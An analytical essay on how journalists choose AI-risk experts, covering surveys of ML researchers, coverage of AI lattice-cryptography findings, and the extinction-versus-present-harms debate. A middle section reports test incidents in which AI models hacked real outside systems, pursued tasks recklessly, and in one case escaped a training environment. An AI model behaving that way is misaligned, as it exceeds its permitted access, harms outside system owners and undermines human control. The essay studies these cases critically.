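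Gerken's guideline also assumes that experts know where their field ends. In *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, one interviewee complained of people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without saying where their expertise lies. Yet the interviewees found their areas of expertise hard to define. Some thought their training might qualify them to discuss neighbouring fields at a level well above a layperson's. Other people speak outside their field to make a claim more persuasive. *Identifying fake experts*, an analysis of fact-checked misinformation about climate change and COVID-19, lists this epistemic trespassing, along with selective quotation, among the devices that lend false claims credibility.

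### A question no single field owns

A strict ban on trespassing would silence everybody on AI risk, because whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a "hybridized" question. Ballantyne uses that term for questions that need evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer well. What caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs is another example, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have something to contribute. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one AI researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and another, Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

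To arrive at a number like that, a person has to estimate several things:

- whether anyone will build systems capable of causing a catastrophe, which is mainly a question about machine learning;
- whether those systems would pursue goals their makers didn't intend, which AI safety researchers study;
- whether the systems could get into the computers they would need, which security specialists know most about;
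- whether companies and governments would fail to stop them, which is a matter for political scientists and historians.

The overall probability of a catastrophe of this kind is the product of the four answers, with each estimate assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a machine learning researcher knows the first answer exactly but can only guess that each of the other three lies between 5% and 50%. The product of those three could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 8. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why even complete knowledge of one part of the question barely narrows the overall estimate.

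So the reply succeeds against anyone who wants a single field, including AI safety, to have the last word. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post answering Ballantyne, asks, "Who gets to define the boundaries of expertise?" A group of researchers could claim a subject and then call everyone else a trespasser. AI safety is open to this suspicion because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini pointed out, many people in the field define it by catastrophes from future systems. Someone who thinks such catastrophes unlikely has little reason to join, so safety researchers may agree about the danger more than equally well-informed outsiders would.

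However, the reply doesn't entitle any one person to answer the whole question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of a scientist who can assess claims about the evolution of viruses but typically can't assess whether lockdowns do more good than harm. The paper also argues that a layperson who tries to judge which of two experts to trust is doing something closely akin to trespassing, which is awkward for reporters. They need less specialist knowledge to split a question into parts than to choose between the answers.

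### What machine learning researchers know about AI safety

Machine learning researchers are the people reporters are most likely to treat as experts on AI as a whole, so it matters how much they know about AI safety. The most direct evidence is Field's survey of 111 people working in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field was also taking part. Field defined "expert" broadly, requiring only a year of professional experience or some graduate coursework in machine learning. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

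Academics made up 66.3% of the respondents, industry staff 16.3% and AI safety researchers 9.3%. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, presumably because some respondents didn't give their occupation. If the total was 86, eight were safety researchers.

One of the statements was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 43% of respondents agreed. Field gives average scores rather than percentages for each group, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers disagreed firmly, averaging 1.57, while academics (3.27) and industry staff (3.57) leaned slightly towards agreement.

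The safety researchers' average almost certainly comes from only seven people, since all nine of their averages are sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). With so few people, one answer could change it substantially. If one of those who answered 1 had answered 5, the average would have been 2.14. Most of the safety researchers also came from the same fellowship. The figures for academics are more reliable, but people with strong views about AI safety may have been more willing to answer, as Field acknowledges.

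The two larger groups weren't dismissive either. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought that the risks are generally overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them. A reporter who asked these people only one of the questions would hear only one of those views.

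The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of each term, or had heard of it and knew nothing more.

| Term | Academics | All respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI safety* | | |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| *Machine learning* | | |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
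| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither can succeed once it is off. Many arguments for catastrophic risk depend on this idea, and 63% of the respondents knew at most its name.

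In the abstract, however, Field writes that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. This can't be right, because the table implies that at least 37% had. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The 63% in the table is the figure to use for unfamiliarity.

Some of this unfamiliarity comes from ordinary specialisation. About two fifths of the respondents were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, which represent how many variables depend on one another, but that doesn't show they don't understand machine learning. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, is even more obscure. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence",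 but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

Safety researchers can also have gaps in their knowledge of machine learning. The respondents most concerned about catastrophe knew somewhat less machine learning than the others, and the safety researchers had particular trouble with harder terms such as Markov random fields. If a reporter asks a safety researcher how a system works, or whether a new training method will make it much more capable, the researcher may be speaking outside their expertise.

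Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Some evidence supports this. Only 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run in reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

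The reading exercise is the survey's closest test of this explanation. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. One short passage can't replace knowledge of a literature, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation, but there is still little evidence for it. In Ballantyne's terms, many machine learning researchers lack some of the evidence they would need to dismiss AI safety with confidence, though this doesn't mean the safety researchers are right.

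### Warnings that don't name a risk

Reporters can't match an expert to a risk if they don't say which risk they mean. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited, free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Software labelled 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation described, such as a warning or a statement. Warnings' share of the labels tripled after the release. Statements by named or unnamed speakers also became more common, which the researchers attribute partly to reporters quoting experts more often.

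Two people then read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period, and recorded the danger each described. The share describing very broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13% to 28% by one reader's count, and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Ryazanov and colleagues also noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" with no further explanation.

The share of sentences that presented AI as a source of danger, specific or not, also roughly doubled, from 35% to 64% for the first reader and from 31% to 67.5% for the second. Among those sentences alone, the share with unspecified threats rose from 37% to 44% for one reader and fell from 52% to 45% for the other. Each warning was apparently about as vague as before, but reporters were printing far more of them. The readers saw only single sentences, and an article might have named the risk in the next one. Even so, after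 ChatGPT's release, nearly half of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous didn't, on their own, indicate which kind of expert should be speaking.

### An attack on codes that nobody uses yet at that size

Two stories from 2026 show how quickly news can pass from one field to another. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of mathematical results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have built codes on hard problems about lattices because they expect future quantum computers to break much of the encryption now in use. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some of these problems, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice code.

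Mathematicians and cryptographers can judge whether the mathematics is right. In this case a computer had done much of the checking, because the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step. A correct proof doesn't settle whether anyone's data is in danger. Cryptanalysts, who specialise in breaking codes, can answer that by working out what resources the attack would need against real systems.

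In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers assessed a new attack. Against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The attack is important because the computation it needs grows more slowly as keys get larger. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^512. At n = 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one takes 2^1728, which is far fewer but still impossible to carry out.

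NIST, which issues the standards, reached a similar conclusion about present systems. It said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* of 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

News outlets drew on different people for the same reassurance. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, a story for the security site CyberScoop, relied on outside reviewers and on Anthropic itself. The Record, another security site, credited "cryptographers", the right profession, in its headline. Otto's story also included the claim that the research weakened the mathematics behind the two standards "only slightly". That matches neither part of CIRG's account, which is that the attack is no improvement on earlier ones at the sizes in use but a large improvement in the long run.

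How organisations should respond to the attack is a question for security engineers and standards bodies, who know how long it takes to replace a code and what can go wrong. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new codes, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older ones than the new attack needs. It also advised using the highest security level an application can support and making individual codes easy to replace. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) attributed to "industry experts" the stronger conclusion that the results "underscore the need to accelerate the transition". An attack on the new codes is, by itself, an odd reason to adopt them faster.

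A different discovery gave a better reason to hurry. The next day, 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to the new codes. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) presented that call alongside the lattice papers, so a reader could easily have thought that one had prompted the other. On 5 December, after Chowdhary wrote, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI explaining that the government had been referring to unrelated weaknesses, which researchers at the two companies had separately found in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Even without that statement, a cryptographer would have had reason to ask why an attack on the new codes should make anyone adopt them sooner.

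The lattice papers also raise questions about AI that cryptographers can only partly answer. Cryptographers can say how hard the problem was and whether the method is original. Machine learning researchers are better placed to say how much human help the model needed and whether it could do the same in another branch of mathematics. Whether a company should release such a model is partly a question for AI safety and security specialists and partly a political one. *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) covers both the code-breaking and AI's role in it. Covering both in one story is reasonable, but it calls for at least two kinds of source.

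Reporters had faced much the same problem in July, with an earlier discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength but affected no system in use. CyberScoop quoted a senior vice president of Keyfactor, which provides identity and cryptography management. Someone in that job probably knows a good deal about how businesses replace old codes, but the job title alone is no evidence that the person can judge a new attack on lattice-based cryptography. Keyfactor also has a commercial interest in customers taking such attacks seriously.

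### Security tests that reached real systems

The second story began as a cybersecurity story and soon became one about AI safety. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

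The owners of the systems and the security specialists who investigate break-ins can establish what the models reached and what damage they did. They work from the records an intruder leaves behind, and it makes little difference to their work whether the intruder was a person or a program.

The engineers who set up the tests and traditional safety engineers are the right people to ask why the models could reach the internet at all. A fault tree would show that the break-ins required both an open connection and a model that carried on when it should have stopped, so fixing either would have prevented them. A news story is likely to dwell on the model if it quotes only an AI safety researcher, and on the connection if it quotes only a network engineer.

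AI safety researchers have the most to say about why the models carried on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the behaviour was misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A machine learning researcher might put more weight on the models' instructions, which stated that nothing around them was real, or on training that rewards a model for finishing its task. Choosing between these explanations would require the full records and probably new experiments with different instructions, so even a skilled investigation of the break-in wouldn't settle the matter. The company that built the models was in the best position to study those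 records and run the experiments, but it also had the most at stake in the answer.

The broadest question about such incidents is whether AI systems are escaping human control, and a headline can imply an answer without the writer intending it. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's headline was "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", while the *Indian Express* called the Google case the "first known breakout by Google's AI". A security specialist can verify "hacked" from the victim's records. "Breakout" suggests that a confined system got out by its own efforts, and verifying that requires knowing how the testers confined it and what the model did to get out. In Anthropic's four cases, the configuration error had already opened the way out, so "breakout" would have been misleading, though "hacked"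 would have been accurate.

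## Whether extinction warnings crowd out other AI harms

Many researchers in AI ethics say that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from other harms from AI. A newspaper has only one lead story a day, and these researchers think editors too often choose an AI "breakout" over, for example, a story about a welfare office whose software wrongly accused people of fraud. People who take the extinction warnings seriously complain instead that reporters print them but treat them as marketing or science fiction.

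The argument resurfaced in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), his posts soon dominated headlines and cable news, and other people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then gave their own warnings.

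### Two complaints about the same warnings

The crowding-out complaint comes mostly from people who study harms that AI has already caused. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of it. Timnit Gebru, a former Google AI ethics researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems, such as misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and shuts other people out.

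The complaint that extinction warnings crowd out other AI harms can be right even if extinction is possible. It is most persuasive as a point about how long stories take to report. A reporter can write up a famous scientist's warning in an hour, while showing that a hiring tool discriminates may take months of work on records the employer would rather keep private. The warning also makes a better story. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one participant from the arts and humanities said that vivid thought experiments make runaway AI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

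Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is concerned about the loss of engineering methods rather than news coverage. She and Myers West described a "safety revisionism" that pushes those methods out. If she is right, counting articles would miss the damage, because a newspaper could cover military AI every week without ever quoting anyone who knows how to assess a weapon.

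*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But the paper also argues that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't capture what AI may do in the global South. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before large language models existed. A list of present harms drawn up in London or Washington may therefore crowd out harms already occurring in other countries.

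*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how people assess risk in public, makes the opposing complaint, objecting to the tone of the *Nature* editorial and of a *Washington Post* piece published a week later. The *Post* called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared the claims to religion. More recently, the magazine *Prospect* introduced Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* by calling extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

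People who object to this tone point to the stakes. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and experts' estimates differ enormously, but a reporter who thinks the danger is even possible has good reason to investigate it before dismissing it.

Coxon anticipated the charge that such warnings are marketing and denied it. He wrote that he had heard many executives and senior researchers express fear, but that they soften their language in the press to sound sensible, which would be the opposite of hype. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He is therefore a good witness to what his colleagues believe, but has much less authority on whether they are right. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening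 people would be a risky strategy for a company, since frightened officials may regulate it. Still, a warning can be sincere and also good for business, and its motive doesn't settle whether it is true.

The two complaints, about how much coverage extinction warnings get and what reporters do with it, are compatible. An outlet could run extinction stories every day without explaining how the extinction is supposed to happen.

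### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the crowding-out argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where they rarely spell out the steps. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it like this:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future systems.
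2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of extinction distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To test the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists and whether talk of extinction causes it. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted the money and also caused much of the fear. Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their own industries, and they usually played risks down.

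They find less evidence of the other two effects. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline, which suggests the company does not talk only about the distant future. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

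These examples count against the claim that companies and politicians have stopped dealing with present harms. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that companies and politicians do less about those harms than they otherwise would. Legislators, for instance, still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so he has a professional interest in the argument failing. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may help with discrimination and do nothing about extinction.

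The second premise needs evidence most, because it assumes that attention is zero-sum. For a newspaper, this means extinction stories would have to take space from stories about documented harms, rather than from stories about phones or football, and readers, funders or officials would have to care less about those harms as a result. Neither is obvious. Product news filled so much of the British coverage in 2018 that a story about extinction could have replaced a product story instead.

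### What extinction headlines did to readers

The best-tested part of this question is whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once, and the samples were balanced between men and women and across political views.

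Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

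Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant how likely they thought the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The researchers added likelihood and impact in the second experiment because they had realised that their capability question might mix the two.

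The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they also calculated adjusted P values, which guard against flukes across many tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
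| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
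| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also positive, though only one of them is statistically significant. If anything, reading about one danger from AI seems to have made people slightly more willing to believe in others.

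The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In that experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the crowding-out complaint predicts. The third experiment was larger and didn't repeat the result. Its estimate of +0.11 had an unadjusted P value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall was probably small. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The second experiment included Britons and had each person rate one statement of each kind, while the third had only Americans, who rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap, or the −0.42 may be due to chance.

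Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps people rated both so high that the scale left little room to show a difference. They may also not grasp the size of the danger, as people who want more serious coverage suspect.

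In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. That describes the evidence more carefully than the paper's title does. Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than months of news. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could rate every one a nine. And the extinction headlines didn't displace other coverage for people who would otherwise have read nothing. Crowding out happens when a reader sees a story about extinction in place of one about discrimination, so the closest test would compare the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate risks.

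Editors, funders and regulators do have to choose which AI harms to focus on, because newspapers have a limited number of reporters, foundations have limited budgets, and regulators can pursue only so many cases. Extinction warnings might change those choices even if they don't change readers' concerns, and the experiments didn't test for that.

### Space in the news

Extinction seems to have taken up a small part of news coverage of AI harms, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported some negative effect of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks, which included loss of control and AI working against human interests, appeared in 7.24% of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in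 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%.

Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk, and privacy appeared in 13.6%. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.86%. On these figures, people who study AI's use of energy and water have a much better case for saying their subject is neglected than people who study bias. Mentions of existential risk were most common in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% in each) and least common in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often (9.1%) than left-leaning ones (6.8%).

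The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to label the harms, and in a test on 1,060 of them it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge for access are probably underrepresented.

The width of a category can matter more than either problem. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into the seven risk types of a widely used list from MIT. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and "discrimination and toxicity" in 20.2%. This safety category is wider than the first study's and also covers chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about such weaknesses, while right-leaning ones wrote more about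 extinction and loss of control. Because the categories differ, someone could cite the first study to show that AI safety gets little attention and the second to show that it gets as much as discrimination.

The label "discrimination" can also mislead, because it covers different kinds of story. Right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Some of the right-leaning outlets' stories were about chatbots that favoured the left, or a Google system that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. When AI ethics researchers say that discrimination gets too little coverage, they mostly mean the kind of story that the left-leaning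 outlets ran.

Even with a small share of coverage, extinction could still have displaced stories about other harms. Testing that would require following the same outlets over time and checking whether stories about other harms became rarer as extinction stories became more common. The closest evidence comes from the sentences about danger that two readers checked for Ryazanov and colleagues. After ChatGPT's release, the share of sentences in which AI posed a more specific danger, calculated by subtracting the vague threats from the total, rose from 22% to 36% by one reader's count and from 15% to 37% by the other's. Some of those sentences may have been about extinction, but the figures fit a growing number of stories about AI's dangers better than a fixed number.

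All these counts stop well before Coxon's resignation, and extinction probably made up a larger share of AI news in September 2026 than in 2024. The counts also sort articles by the harm discussed, not by who is quoted. Nobody seems to have counted how often reporters quote AI safety researchers compared with AI ethics researchers, so the complaint that one group displaces the other remains untested.

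### Money and officials' time

The evidence on money and policy is mostly from 2023, when extinction first became a major news story. Swoboda and colleagues cite search and funding data from that year to argue that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers mostly didn't decline either. When interest in extinction was high, however, people searched for copyright somewhat less than expected given the general interest in AI.

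This evidence is inconclusive. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 awards may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Some funders may even have given more because they feared that extinction was taking over the debate and wanted to correct for it.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the best example of officials spending their time on extinction. Of its four roundtables about risks, three dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but ministers still spent those hours on extinction-related subjects instead of other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit,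 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, though President Trump later rescinded it.

### How outlets sorted the voices in autumn 2026

After Coxon's resignation, several outlets published guides for readers who had lost track of who believed what. The American broadcaster NPR published *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), with a subtitle that includes the phrase "guide to the different factions". It describes a dispute among "competing voices and ideologies", not between two sides. The opening picture shows Gebru, Dario Amodei, the White House adviser David Sacks, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI.

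Writers have been sorting people in the AI debate into factions since at least 2023. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) did so within days of the pause letter. That June, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted at least three extremes and judged that people trying to ward off doomsday "currently command the public A.I. narrative". Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) looked for the motives behind the public statements, including fear of the far future, alarm about chatbots and deepfakes, business revenue and national security.

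Knowing a speaker's faction helps readers understand what the speaker wants, which is useful when the question is whether to pass a law. A list of factions should therefore include Bannon, although he has no technical expertise. But readers can't reliably infer what a speaker knows from their faction. Most such lists would put Gebru and Hinton on opposite sides, although both are computer scientists, and would group Hinton with a worried philosopher. Readers who learn only the factions may conclude that the whole dispute is about loyalty, although parts of it are about checkable facts.

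Other outlets were vaguer. Zeteo called Coxon and eight others "AI experts" in its headline. The broadcaster Scripps titled Brown (2026) *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, but its summary attributed the same claim to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". A reader who trusts researchers and distrusts companies could react differently to those two descriptions. Linehan (2026), in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

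Of the guides, the University of Washington press office's *Q&A* (2026) came closest to sorting people by knowledge. Its writer questioned five of the university's researchers and introduced each by post and department. Those details are only a rough indication of expertise, because a "professor in the Information School" could specialize in many different subjects. The introduction also says that "many AI experts" consider "Terminator-esque" claims a distraction, without naming any. But the answers show what each person could contribute. The first question was about the break-ins by Anthropic's models and a similar case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a training environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

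Noah Smith, a computer scientist, said that outsiders didn't know enough about the systems' access and safeguards to judge how dangerous they were. Ryan Calo, who teaches law, found the behaviour concerning but wondered about the timing, and whether OpenAI wanted to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's. Chirag Shah, of the Information School, partly agreed with Gebru that the big laboratories were creating a scare to distract from real problems, but he also agreed with Hinton about the security threats, so he didn't fit neatly into either camp.

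Franziska Roesner was also somewhat alarmed, but because companies were running complex, connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing. She said the results would not surprise security experts, but people had "sensationalized" them as AI risk. Her complaint suggests a form of crowding out that would not show up in any of the counts. An article can cover a break-in at length but discuss only runaway AI, and not the missing safeguards that let the break-in happen.

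## What climate and vaccine coverage showed about false balance

Most of the evidence that quoting both sides misleads readers comes from coverage of climate change and vaccines. On both subjects, the relevant experts came to agree almost completely while newspapers kept giving space to people who disagreed, so researchers could compare the coverage with what the experts thought. The climate research is more detailed and covers enough years to show this practice starting and then fading.

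### Global warming in four American newspapers

For *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched for "global warming" in the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news articles, excluding opinion pieces and letters, and read a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were warming the planet. They sorted the 340 by how much weight each gave to the view that people were contributing to the warming and how much to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it.

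| How the article treated the cause of warming | Share of 340 articles |
| --- | --- |
| Only the human contribution | 5.9% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Both views, with roughly equal attention | 52.7% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on doubt | 6.2% |

The researchers took the state of the science mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and judged that articles in the second row came closest to it. The first two rows add up to 41%, so the other 59% of articles suggested either that scientists were evenly divided or that the doubters had the better case.

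In 1995, for example, a *Washington Post* article quoted Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist at a London forecasting firm, who predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the man-made greenhouse theory as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century". In the passage that Boykoff and Boykoff reproduce, the reporter doesn't say how few climate scientists would have agreed with Corbyn.

In 1988 and 1989 the newspapers mostly emphasised the human contribution to warming. A NASA scientist, James Hansen, had just told Congress that warming was under way, and George H. W. Bush was promising in his presidential campaign to act on it. Balanced articles abruptly became the norm in 1990, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople began to appear in the news. Boykoff and Boykoff point to earlier research which found that scientists were the most cited sources in 1988, but that government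 officials, often using the sceptics' findings, overtook them in 1989 and 1990.

The study applies much the same standard to all 15 years, which is harsh on the earlier reporters. In the mid-1990s the IPCC described the human effect on climate only as "discernible". By 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause of warming since 1950. A reporter who presented natural variation as a possible cause in 1991 was therefore closer to the science than one who did so in 2002. But newspaper coverage differed significantly from the scientists' view in every year from 1990 to 2002, so the charge of false balance is well supported for at least the later years.

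### Whether readers were misled

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming. They classed 78.2% as balanced because the articles gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and compulsory. They counted this as bias too because, they argued, scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action.

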